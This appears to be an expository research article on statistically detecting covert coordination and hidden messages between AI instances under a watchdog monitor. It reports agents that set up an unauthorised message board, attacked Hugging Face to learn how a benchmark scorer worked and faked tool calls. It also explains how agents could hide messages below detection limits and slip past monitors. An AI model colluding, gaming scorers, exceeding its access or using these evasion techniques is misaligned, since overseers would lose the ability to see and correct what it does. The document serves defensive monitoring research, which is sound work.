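# Statistical evidence that AI instances are coordinating covertly when their messages cannot be read

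## What must be shown when the message cannot be read

AI systems coordinate covertly when they act together on information that their human overseers do not see being passed. This has become a practical concern because companies now run many copies, or instances, of one model at the same time, each with its own task and its own record of what it has read and done. Nobody can read everything the instances write, so developers now commonly have a second AI system read it, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). This second system, the watchdog, reports suspected wrongdoing to a human. It may have good grounds to suspect a covert channel, which is any route by which information passes without the overseer's knowledge, such as the choice of words in an ordinary message or the delay before a reply. If it cannot read what passes through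 the channel, it has to make its case from statistics.

Cryptographers have studied this situation since the 1980s as the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only by letters, which the warden reads. He lets letters through if they look innocent, partly because he hopes to slip in a forgery of his own. The prisoners accept these terms because they cannot plan without letters. They need a way to hide their plans in innocent-looking letters and a way to recognise a forgery. Steganography is the general name for hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that its presence goes unnoticed. It differs from encryption because an encrypted letter is obviously secret.

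Most of the prisoners' problem carries over when the prisoners are two AI instances and the warden is a watchdog. The prisoners, though, could have agreed on a code before their arrest. The instances have had no chance to do this, but they share their training, so one can often guess which code the other would find obvious. The watchdog also has an advantage, because a developer can examine and rerun a model in ways that a warden cannot with a prisoner. The developer can come close to seeing what the model is thinking, and to replaying the same situation a thousand times to see what it writes when it is planning nothing.

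### What a decoded message proves

An accusation of secret coordination normally rests on a decoded message. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a good example of such a message. They asked Google's model Gemini 3.5 Flash to hide a short phrase in an answer using binary code. The answer begins "That old union was soon made the first", whose words have 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters. Replacing even numbers with 0 and odd numbers with 1 gives 01110011, the standard computer code for the letter s. Decoding 96 words this way gives the phrase "serene lakes".

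Anyone can repeat that count, so a human who receives it from a watchdog does not have to trust the watchdog. A match is also unlikely to be a coincidence. Tailor and colleagues ran six search procedures of this kind on 1,500 texts, looking each time for a phrase that the writer had not been asked to hide, and found no match. A decoded message also establishes what the writers were discussing, which odd wording cannot do, however much of it there is. If the prisoners' letter mentions a wall and an hour, a reader knows what they were writing about.

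Without the decoded message, the human has to follow a statistical argument, someone has to estimate the probability of a coincidence, and other evidence has to show the purpose of the exchange.

When an AI model decodes a hidden message, its answer may be partly a guess. Tailor and colleagues changed one letter in each of several hidden phrases, turning "media molds us" into "meeia molds us", for example, and asked Gemini to read them. In 44 of 58 cases, it returned the original phrase, which was no longer there, and in only four did it return the altered one. A mechanical count avoids this error. A failure to decode also proves little. In 168 texts, a mechanical check found the hidden phrase, but the model that had written the text could not recover it even with the code in its instructions.

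### Four claims

When there is no message to show, the word "coordination" tends to cover four different claims, and evidence for one easily passes for evidence for another. In rising order of strength they are:

1. *The behaviour is unusual.* Instances write or act in ways that innocent instances seldom do. A new prompt or a software fault can have the same effect.
2. *The behaviour is correlated.* What one instance does goes along with what another does, more often than chance allows. Instances with the same training can behave alike without exchanging a word.
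3. *Information passed between them.* Something that one instance put out changed what another knew or did. The information may still be trivial, and the sender may have leaked it without any aim.
4. *They used it against the people they serve.* This is what most people mean by collusion. It takes evidence of harm or purpose on top of evidence of contact.

The claims are ordered by how serious they are. Evidence can support a more serious claim without first supporting the less serious ones, because a good enough code passes information while leaving every message looking normal.

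Each available test supports only some of these claims. Comparing suspect messages with innocent ones can show that the suspect ones are unusual, and comparing the decisions of several instances can show that they are correlated. Showing that information passed between instances requires a more intrusive test, such as rewriting the messages to see whether the coordination breaks down, or checking whether the recipient gains more from a message than an outsider would. A harmful outcome, such as bad code that a reviewing instance repeatedly approved, is relevant to the claim of misuse, but a careless reviewer can cause the same harm without receiving any message.

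### Testing against chance

A statistical test compares the observations with what we would expect under an innocent explanation, called the null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that the AI instances did not communicate covertly.

Suppose two people in separate rooms each toss a coin twenty times and write down the results. A third person suspects them of signalling and counts the tosses on which the two lists agree, having decided beforehand to raise the alarm at fifteen or more. If the coins are fair and nobody is signalling, each pair of tosses agrees with probability one half, so the count should be around ten. It still reaches fifteen or more about 2.1% of the time, which is the test's false-positive rate. If the two are signalling and each pair agrees with probability three quarters, the count reaches fifteen or more about 62% of the time. This is the test's power, the rate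 at which it raises the alarm when people are signalling.

Power depends heavily on how strong the signal is. If the pair agrees on only six tosses in ten, the power falls to about 13%. More data raises it. With 200 tosses and an alarm at 115 agreements, the power against the same signal rises to nearly 80%, while the false-positive rate stays near 2%. Slight coordination between two instances over a few messages may therefore be undetectable by any test with a tolerable false-positive rate.

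The p-value is the probability that an innocent pair would agree at least as often as the observed pair did. For sixteen agreements out of twenty, it is about 0.6%. It is not the probability that the observed pair is innocent, which also depends on how common signalling is.

All of these numbers depend on the coins being fair. Two coins that each land heads nine times in ten will agree on 82% of tosses without any communication, and two instances of one model are somewhat like those coins, since they share biases. A tiny p-value may then mean only that the null hypothesis was wrong about how the instances behave when they aren't coordinating.

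### The Hugging Face incident

AI instances have coordinated without permission on a large scale. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI intended to keep the instances isolated, but they downloaded software packages from the same internal repository, and one of them found that it could create directories there. Its first message to the others was a directory named zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700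 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find clues about how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

This record supports all four claims because the investigators could read it. The messages were in compressed but ordinary English. METR also had the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, and in one of them an agent called the repository "a covert mailbox among agents". The shared files were in a standard public format, and METR decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 it identified; most of the others were damaged or incomplete. The incident is therefore strong evidence of coordination, but it is no evidence that instances can coordinate undetectably. Although the channel was unauthorised, anyone who looked in the right place could read its contents.

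Even so, the messages were hard to read. Agents often seemed to understand immediately a message that contained too little context for anyone else. METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which missed data and invented differences.

On 4 July, before this board existed, agents put so much traffic through the repository that it broke down, and a security investigation followed. OpenAI wiped the repository and resumed its experiments on 7 July, and agents were messaging again by the next day. To a watchdog who could not read the messages, such an outage would be evidence only that something unusual was going on. The logs were not entirely reliable either. METR found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, where the record showed one command but the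 system had run another. These were small trials, and the agents' reasoning concerned fooling the automated scorer, but a statistical test that relied on such logs would start from false data. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, some agents also began to sign their messages cryptographically. Signatures guard against forgery, as they do for the prisoners, but they do not hide what a message says.

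### Why hiding could pay

As far as the record shows, the July agents had little reason to disguise their wording. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) describes when agents would have a reason. In its formal version of the prisoners' problem, agents exchange messages over shared channels while a monitor watches. The monitor may see only the channels, or it may also see the agents' internal states and be able to rerun them. It may be passive, or it may be active and able to insert messages. These differences determine which tests the monitor can perform, since one that can only read messages cannot test the effect of rewriting them.

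To communicate secretly, the agents must settle on a set of possible messages and a way to encode and decode them, all without discussing it. They can rely on knowledge they share, or on a focal point, a choice that stands out to both. Communication has succeeded to some degree when the mutual information I(m; m̂) between the secret m and the recipient's estimate m̂ is greater than zero, even if the recipient does not get the whole message right. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent.

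An agent's incentives can favour secret collusion. Suppose its objective is J = g + h, where g measures success at the task and h covers the conditions attached to it, such as not breaking the law. Collusion raises g, and getting caught lowers h. If honest work scores 10, collusion adds 4 and getting caught subtracts 6, then honest agents score 10, open colluders 8 and secret colluders 14. Motwani and colleagues rank open collusion below honesty in general, which holds only if the penalty exceeds the gain. Secret collusion scores highest either way. They stress that agents need not intend to deceive, because optimising a badly specified objective can be enough to produce secret collusion.

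With the same numbers, if a watchdog catches secret colluders with probability p, their expected score is 14 − 6p. This drops below the honest score only when p exceeds two thirds, so a test that catches colluders less often than that would leave the incentive to collude in place.

### How well models hide messages

In 2024, models' ability to coordinate covertly lagged behind their incentive to do so. Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could agree with a copy of itself on a simple code about 56% of the time and on a complex one about 16%. When two copies tried to coordinate through hidden messages under an overseer, they succeeded undetected in about 26% of attempts. In a more worrying case study, GPT-4 held insider information it had been told not to share, and refused to give a user investment advice based on it. It passed the information on once it shared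 a code with the user that the overseer seemed not to know.

Tailor and colleagues provide much newer measurements, from October 2026. They gave three small, cheap models an everyday question, a phrase of up to four words and one of six codes, and asked for a normal-looking answer with the phrase hidden in it. The same model, given the code, then tried to recover the phrase. Across 2,400 answers per model, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 89% of the phrases, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 59% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 53%. These rates cannot be compared with GPT-4's 26%, because they count every recovered phrase, even if the answer would have aroused suspicion. The experimenters also supplied the code, which AI instances coordinating covertly would have to find for themselves.

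The more important result for a watchdog is that the models differed greatly in which messages they could read. Tailor and colleagues took 158 answers that hid a phrase in the lengths of the words, nearly all of them written by Gemini, and gave the same texts and instructions to all three models. Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. The instructions mentioned binary code but not word lengths, so the models had to work out where the digits were. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly could not, and a watchdog built on a different model from the one it watches could fail in the same way. Even the mechanical checker, which had the hidden phrase, could not find where it was encoded in 946 of the 4,821 successful recoveries. Some of these were probably incomplete encodings that the recipient completed by guessing.

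Training can also produce the ability. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes five models fine-tuned to hide 32 secret bits in their text. Training stopped once more than half of the test outputs carried all 32 bits correctly. The models' average scores on standard benchmarks fell by 0.8% to 6.4%, so an ordinary capability check might well miss the change.

In all of these experiments, someone gave the models the code or trained them to hide things. The July agents coordinated of their own accord but did not disguise their messages. So far, none of this evidence shows agents doing both. However, Taylor and colleagues, who test new models before release at the UK AI Security Institute, find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

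Hidden messages often make the text look strange. Tailor and colleagues had an AI monitor score answers for suspiciousness without knowing the phrase or the code. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random answer with a hidden phrase above a random answer without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. The monitor reached 0.98 on answers where Gemini's binary digits could be read from word lengths, but only 0.72 where they could be read from whether each word began with a letter in the first or second half of the alphabet. The two groups of answers came from slightly different sets of questions, which may account for part of the gap, but the model and the instruction were the same in both.

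## Steganalysis: comparing messages with innocent text

Steganalysis means detecting that a text hides a message without reading the message. It is possible because most codes alter the text that carries them. For example, a writer whose code calls for a word with an even number of letters will sometimes pass over the most natural word. These small departures add up over many sentences, and a watchdog that knows how the text would otherwise have looked can measure them. This can show that the messages are unusual, which is the weakest of the four claims in the previous section.

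### How the test works

The watchdog first collects innocent messages that match the suspect ones as closely as possible in author, topic and length. It uses them to estimate the reference distribution, which is how likely each message would be if it were innocent.

Nearly every message longer than a few words is unique, so the watchdog cannot estimate these probabilities by counting whole messages. Instead, it reduces each message to a few measurable features. Some are simple counts, such as how often a word occurs or how many spaces follow a full stop. Others come from a language model, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it. A token with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits.

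Hiding a message sometimes makes text more predictable, although one would expect it to force the writer into unlikely words. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing between. Human-written film reviews averaged 254. Texts that hid messages with one common code averaged 119, which made them suspiciously predictable.

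The watchdog then scores each message. If it knows the code, the best score is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the message under the code divided by its probability in innocent text. No other score gives more power at the same false-positive rate. The watchdog seldom knows the code, so it trains a classifier on innocent texts and on texts with known codes, assuming that the unknown code leaves similar traces.

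The last step is to choose a threshold τ and flag a message x when its score f(x) is at least τ. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes text steganalysis in general this way. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes scoring a set of innocent control cases and setting τ so that only 1% of them score above it. This requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it needs about a hundred controls for a 1% false-positive rate and a thousand for 0.1%.

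### An example with two synonyms

Suppose innocent text has "big" 80% of the time and "large" 20% of the time wherever either word would fit. A writer hides one bit in each of these places by writing "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. An encrypted message has about as many zeros as ones, so each word appears about half the time in the coded text.

Each "large" multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each "big" multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A text with fifteen of each is therefore about 800 times as probable under the code as in innocent writing. A text with six "large" and 24 "big" is about 325 times as probable in innocent writing as under the code.

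Because the ratio depends only on how often "large" occurs, the watchdog can simply count. These are the results if it allows a false-positive rate of at most 1%:

| Choices seen | Alarm if "large" occurs at least | False-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times | 0.2% | 6% |
| 10 | 6 times | 0.6% | 38% |
| 20 | 9 times | 1.0% | 75% |
| 30 | 12 times | 0.9% | 90% |

The watchdog therefore needs only about thirty choices, which carry thirty bits, less than four letters in the standard computer code. Sending "serene lakes" would take 96 bits. A more patient sender can make detection harder by hiding a bit in only one place out of three and writing normally elsewhere. "Large" then makes up 30% of the choices, and the watchdog needs more than 200 choices for the same statistical power.

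All of this assumes that the 20% figure is right. If the suspect innocently writes "large" 35% of the time, the alarm set at twelve out of thirty goes off for about 35% of its innocent texts.

### How well trained detectors perform

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, built a detector of this kind and tested it on answers from two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They hid messages in the answers using two codes. The token-rank code uses a secret key to split the eight most likely next tokens into two groups, and each bit of the message determines which group the writer must choose from. This hides one bit in every token but often forces the writer to use a less likely token. The synonym code swaps individual words according to a shared list and carried only one to four bits per answer.

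The detector was a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. It used 17 features. Two other language models each supplied five, including the average log probability of the tokens and the share of unusually improbable tokens. Five more measured how much these two models disagreed. The last two measured whether the answer addressed the question and how much its meaning appeared to shift when a model paraphrased it.

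On topics that the detector had not seen in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.986 against the token-rank code and 0.725 against the synonym code. The number of alarms depended heavily on the threshold:

| Texts flagged, out of 104 | Token-rank code | Synonym code | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold (aimed at 1% false positives) | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| Loose threshold | 104 | 72 | 35 |

At the strict threshold, the detector missed half of the token-rank messages, despite an AUROC of 0.986. It was no more likely to flag a synonym message than an innocent text. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because one false alarm in 104 innocent texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

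The weak result on synonyms is probably due more to short messages than to poorly chosen features. A separate classifier trained only on the synonym code reached an AUROC of just 0.738. In the example with "big" and "large", four choices gave a power of only 6%. A watchdog can compensate by averaging the scores of many messages from the same sender. If the scores were normally distributed and the messages independent, an AUROC of 0.725 would give a power above 90% over twenty messages, at 1% false positives. But averaging removes only chance variation. If the sender has an innocent habit that slightly raises the score of each message, averaging over twenty messages makes the habit look as suspicious as a code.

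False alarms matter more when hidden messages are rare. Hidden messages often make up less than 1% of all messages on social media, according to *FADRW* (2026), which proposes a training method for such imbalanced data. If one message in a hundred carried the token-rank code, the strict threshold would give about 49 true alarms and 95 false ones in every 10,000 messages.

Much of the research reports better figures than these, but on an easier problem. Of the 60 detection methods that Yan and colleagues reviewed, 46 used a collection of tweets from 2009, 43 used film reviews from 2011 and 31 used news articles from 2017. Researchers usually take human-written sentences from these collections as the innocent texts and have a language model write the texts with hidden messages. A detector can then score well just by telling human writing from machine writing. That doesn't help a watchdog, because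 an AI instance's innocent messages are machine-written too.

The 2024 experiments by Bai and colleagues show how large this effect may be. They fine-tuned Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, and it classified 78% to 91% of texts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Older neural detectors classified 61% to 82% correctly, and Llama without fine-tuning did little better than guessing. Short texts were harder, with accuracy below 80% for sentences of fewer than ten tokens and above 90% for those of more than twenty. They also trained a general detector and tested it on Discop, a method of hiding messages that leaves the language model's word probabilities unchanged. The detector flagged 761 of 999 Discop texts and wrongly flagged 53 of 1,000 human-written ones. Discop text should be statistically identical to what the same model writes when it hides nothing, so the most likely explanation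 is that the detector had learnt to recognise machine writing.

In theory, no test of the text can detect codes of this type. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) presents a newer one. Two fine-tuned detectors did no better than guessing against it, and human readers also struggled.

There is little evidence on how well detectors handle codes that were absent from their training, which is what a watchdog most needs to know. Bai and colleagues trained detectors on one code and tested them on two others, and fine-tuned Llama performed almost as well when moved between two of the three. But all three codes worked by steering the next-word choices of the same small model, GPT-2, so a detector that recognised GPT-2's writing would have worked on any of them. Dimgba and Williams held topics out of the training data, but not codes. Ghanem rightly says that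 training and testing should never share a code, but the results in that paper are labelled as placeholders, and the measurements have not yet been made.

### Asking a language model whether a text looks suspicious

The other common approach is to ask a language model, without training it on examples, whether anything in the text looks out of place. Because the model has not been trained to detect any particular code, its accuracy gives some idea of how well detection works on unfamiliar codes.

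Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, checked such a judge carefully because their other experiments depended on it. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, rated texts from 1 to 10 on whether they contained anything that did not serve the task. A rating of 3 or below counted as innocuous, and 94% to 99% of ordinary answers from the datasets met that standard.

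Most of the hidden messages also passed the judge. Four codes hid numbers in the formatting: capital letters at the start of words, extra spaces, bold or italic sentences, and extra line breaks. The judge passed 93% to 100% of these texts, about the same share as for ordinary answers. A simple program that counted spaces would easily detect the second code, which the judge usually missed.

The wording of the instructions may have made the judge more lenient. They told it to ignore quality issues such as typos, and it could mistake a stray capital or a double space for one. When the code put single words in bold or italics, the judge passed 91% of texts under the basic instructions, but only 64% under a version that mentioned hidden information. The two versions also used different texts and slightly different codes, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the wording. A newer and larger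 judge might notice more, but the AI monitor that Tailor and colleagues used was also much better at some codes than at others.

The judge can also flag odd text that is harmless. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 whose written reasoning sometimes contains strange strings of words. Nobody has established whether these encode anything or are a by-product of training.

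Schulz and colleagues chose five words, among them "overshadow", "disclaim" and "marinade", inspired by those that recur in o3's reasoning. When they put such words in front of ordinary answers, the judge gave an average score of 9.9 out of 10 and passed none of the texts. Animal names got the same score. The words did encode numbers in this experiment, but the judge had no information showing that, and it would presumably have given the same scores if they had meant nothing. The score measures how out of place a text looks, so the July agents' terse but readable messages would probably have scored high too.

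### Where the innocent text comes from

The researchers in the experiments above knew which texts were innocent because they produced both kinds themselves, but a watchdog can't be sure which are. Anwar and colleagues point out that this makes the classical test circular. The watchdog needs a sample of the suspect model's innocent writing, but to be sure that the sample is innocent, it must already be able to tell which texts hide something. Their objection concerns models' written reasoning, but it applies equally to messages between instances. There are three obvious ways around it.

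**Text from before the suspected training.** Developers usually keep earlier versions of a model. If a particular round of training is suspected of teaching the model to signal, text from the version before that round should contain no signals. But the same training also changes the model's style for ordinary reasons. If o3's strange words are a by-product of training, a comparison with the earlier version would flag them just as it would flag a hidden code. The developer could separate the two by repeating the training without whatever is thought to have encouraged signalling, but this is expensive and requires a good guess about the cause. The earlier version may also signal, since even GPT-4 could sometimes agree on a code with a copy of itself without special training.

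The developer can give the same model the same task in isolation, with no other instance to signal to, and use what it writes as the reference. Ghanem's control cases are broadly similar. This keeps the model's style constant, which is an advantage over using an earlier version. But an instance may not know that it is alone, or it may leave a message for whoever finds it, as the agent that opened the July message board did. If the model signals out of habit, the controls will contain signals too.

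Even a small share of coded texts among the controls severely limits the test's power. Suppose one control text in ten carries the code, and the watchdog sets its threshold so that only 1% of the controls exceed it. Even if every control above the threshold is coded, they make up only a tenth of the coded controls. If the suspects use the same code in the same way, the test will catch at most a tenth of them, however good its features are. In general, if a share c of the controls is coded and the allowed false-positive rate is α, the power cannot exceed α/c.

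Isolation can also produce false alarms, because people and models write differently when they have a reader. A request to a colleague contains greetings, names and questions that a private note lacks. Avoiding this would require controls addressed to a reader who cannot use a code, such as a human or an unrelated model. The suspect must also believe that the reader is real, without behaving better because of the situation.

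**Text from a different model** avoids contamination as long as that model does not share the code, which is less certain if the two models had similar training. But normal writing varies a great deal between models, so Anwar and colleagues doubt that a reference taken from one will fit another. In the synonym example, one model used "large" 20% of the time in innocent text and the other 35%, and this difference was enough to raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 35%. Bai and colleagues found a similar problem with real detectors. Fine-tuned Llama still performed well when the code changed, but it lost much of its accuracy when they trained it on one collection of texts and tested it on another, since wording that is normal in a tweet can be odd in a film review.

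These references fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use more than one. A contaminated reference mainly makes the watchdog miss real signalling, while a badly matched one mainly causes false alarms. A message that differs from the model's earlier writing, its writing in isolation and the writing of other models is harder to dismiss than one that differs from only one of them. The difference could still be an innocent habit that the latest version has only when it writes to other instances of itself.

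Anwar and colleagues think text statistics can be useful as a first screening that takes few resources. For cases that need a closer look, they propose comparing how much a message helps its recipient with how much it helps an outsider, instead of using the reference distribution.

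## How far any test of the text can go

Better features and better-matched innocent text would improve the detectors described above, but no detector can find much if a code barely changes the text. Information theory makes this limit precise and gives a rough idea of how many messages a watchdog would need to see before their wording could support an accusation.

### Measuring how much a code changes the text

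Take again the writer who hides bits by choosing between "big" and "large". If the writer is in fact innocent, each choice is on average somewhat more probable in innocent writing than under the code, so evidence of innocence slowly builds up. Relative entropy is the average amount of this evidence per message. If innocent messages follow a distribution P and coded messages a distribution Q, it is

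D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

The sum runs over every possible message x and weights each one by how often innocent instances write it. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

With "large" in 20% of the places in innocent text and 50% in coded text, the relative entropy for one place is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. For the more patient sender, whose share of "large" was 30%, it is 0.026 nats. The patient sender transmits a third as many bits per place but produces less than a seventh as much evidence, so sending the same message produces less evidence in total.

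Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, proposed measuring a hiding method's security by relative entropy. A method is ε-secure if D(P‖Q) is at most ε. Cachin assumes, as cryptographers usually do, that the warden knows everything about the method except the secret key.

### The ceiling on detection

Whatever features it uses, a test ends up dividing all possible messages into those it flags and those it lets through. Its power can exceed its false-positive rate α by no more than the total variation distance, which is the biggest difference between P and Q in the probability of any group of messages. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to √(D/2). Ghanem combines these steps into a ceiling on any test that relies on what the agents visibly do:

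power ≤ α + √(ε/2)

With a single choice between "big" and "large", the best test flags "large", and its power is 30 percentage points above its false-positive rate. The formula allows 31, so the ceiling can be close to what a test really achieves. (Cachin works in bits, which have to be multiplied by 0.69 before they go into this formula.)

Suppose a code has ε = 0.005. The square root of ε/2 is then 0.05, so no test can have a power more than 5 percentage points above its false-positive rate. A test with 1% false positives catches at most 6% of the coded messages. Using a larger language model as the detector cannot raise this limit, because processing a message never increases the relative entropy. The limit holds even for a watchdog that knows the code and the reference distribution exactly. A real watchdog knows neither, so it will do worse. It also cannot calculate the limit for a code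 it has not identified, since that requires ε. Only tests that use something besides the text, such as those that measure what a message does for its recipient, can exceed the limit.

### What many messages add

The relative entropies of independent messages add up, so n messages give a total of nε. The next table applies this to ε = 0.005 and a false-positive rate of 1%. The last column gives the power of the best possible test if the evidence in each message follows a normal distribution.

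| Messages | Total, nε | Ceiling on power | Power of the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 6% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 23% | 3% |
| 200 | 1 | 72% | 18% |
| 400 | 2 | 100% | 37% |
| 1,300 | 6.5 | 100% | 90% |

At 200 messages with the same small leak, a test's power can be at most about 71 percentage points above its false-positive rate. This limit is loose, because the best test would catch only 18% of guilty senders. From 400 messages on, the formula places no limit on power. Cachin gives another limit that applies at any number of messages. A test that never accuses an innocent sender must miss a guilty one with probability at least e^(−nε), which is 37% at 200 messages and 0.7% at 1,000.

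A watchdog therefore has good reason to keep its evidence from one session to the next. If it starts afresh each time, it is limited to the small amount of evidence a single session can provide, and Ghanem names spreading a message across sessions as an evasion that current methods largely miss. A watchdog that sees only a random quarter of the messages needs to watch for four times as long to collect the same amount of evidence. Messages in one conversation are seldom independent, however, so nε is only an approximation.

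### The square-root law

Evidence accumulates as a conversation gets longer, so a sender who wants to avoid detection has to send hidden information at a lower and lower rate. The synonym example shows how much the rate has to fall.

Suppose the sender hides m bits in a text with n usable places, putting each bit in a different place chosen at random. Each place used is 30 percentage points more likely to contain "large", so the text contains about 0.3m more uses of the word than innocent text would. The count in innocent text has a standard deviation of √(n × 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4√n, so the excess is 0.75 × m/√n standard deviations.

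If the sender uses a fixed share of the places, m grows in proportion to n. The excess then grows without limit relative to chance variation, and a simple count will eventually expose it. To stay hidden, the sender must keep m/√n small. This is true even against better tests than counting, because the total relative entropy is about 0.28 × m²/n when the sender uses few of the places. To keep that total below any fixed limit, the sender can let m grow only as fast as √n. This is called the square-root law, because the amount someone can safely hide grows with the square root of the space available.

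If the sender accepts a total of 0.005, which keeps every test's detection rate within 5 percentage points of its false-positive rate, then 10,000 places can hold about 13 bits and a million places about 133, so a hundred times as much text carries only ten times as much hidden information. The 96 bits of "serene lakes" would need about 520,000 places. A single bit, enough for a yes or a no, needs only 56, and collusion may not take much information. In the auctions and review panels that Ghanem proposes as test cases, the colluders need only one to three bits per round, for example to name the winner of a contract.

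*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) proves the law for sequences of independent bits and describes extensions to sequences in which each element depends on the one before. It also shows that the law requires the sender and recipient to share a secret key identifying which places carry the message, and that the key must grow at least in proportion to the message. Two instances that have never been able to agree on anything in private may find it harder to establish this key than to hide the message.

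Experiments on images support the law. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) reports that the largest message that could be hidden in a JPEG file, at a fixed detector error rate, grew as the file size to the power 0.53 or 0.54, close to the 0.5 that the law predicts. Nobody seems to have done the same for messages between AI instances, and ordinary language has longer-range patterns than the sequences in the proofs, so the exact exponent may not carry over. Evidence should still accumulate faster than chance variation hides it, which is the reason for the law.

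### Is there a rate that is always safe?

Ghanem claims that below some fixed rate of covert communication, greater than zero, no test of the agents' visible behaviour does better than chance. If this were true, two instances signalling below that rate could continue undetected forever, however long the watchdog kept its records.

Ghanem supports the claim with a general argument about capacity but does not prove it. The argument is sound for a single decision based on a limited amount of text, but the claim is doubtful when the observer can collect text without limit. At a fixed rate, a code that alters the text at all leaks some fixed amount of evidence ε per round, so the total after n rounds, nε, grows without bound. Cachin shows that for independent rounds, the best test's probability of missing the sender then shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−nε). Ker draws the same conclusion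 about hiding at a fixed rate.

Over a limited period, detection is almost hopeless below a certain rate, and that rate depends on the length of the period. In the synonym example, a sender who accepts a total of 0.005 can use about 0.13% of the places if there are 10,000 of them, and 0.013% if there are a million. There is also no sharp cutoff, because the ceiling rises smoothly with the rate. An operator who wants to use Ghanem's idea should ask how much could have passed unnoticed in a given month's traffic, because no single figure applies to periods of every length.

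A fixed safe rate exists if the code leaves the distribution of the text unchanged, because ε is then zero and nε stays zero for any n.

### Perfectly secure steganography

Cachin calls a method perfectly secure when ε = 0, meaning that coded messages occur with exactly the same probabilities as innocent ones. No test of the text can then do better than guessing, no matter how much computing power the watchdog has or how many messages it reads. The square-root law does not apply to such methods. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin proved that, for a simple kind of source, they can carry hidden information at a constant rate.

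Many practical schemes are designed for a slightly weaker guarantee, computational security. As Yan and colleagues define it, the two kinds of text may differ, but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. For a watchdog with limited computing power, the two guarantees are nearly equivalent.

The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The sender and recipient must share a secret key, which in the standard setting they exchange beforehand over a secure channel (*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, 2024). The sender must also know the exact distribution of innocent messages and be able to choose messages that match it. Ker doubts that anyone can know this distribution for real photographs, which is why research on images has concentrated on imperfect methods.

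*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that the square-root law can fail when the sender writes the covering text instead of altering an existing one. When a language model writes the text, whoever runs the sampling software has the model's exact probabilities and controls the choice of each token. An instance that only writes a reply is less able to hide a message than the software that runs it, because it doesn't see the random numbers or pick the tokens. However, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that AI agents with tools can already build undetectable schemes, although agents working separately rarely settle on exactly the same one.

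A proof of perfect security also does not show that the covering text is innocent. In Cachin's example, the covering text is a string of random bits. An encrypted message looks exactly like such a string, so hiding it there is perfectly secure, but no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. Similarly, a message may match a model's distribution perfectly and still be a strange thing for one instance to send another during a coding task.

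### Replaying the model with its random seed

All these limits apply to a watchdog that has only the text. A developer can also record the random numbers used to produce it. After a model computes its probabilities, the software picks a token with a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the seed and always produces the same sequence from the same seed. Dozens of tokens may be plausible at a given point in a reply, but only one is expected once the seed is known. If a program has been choosing other tokens to carry a message, its output won't match the tokens expected from the recorded seed.

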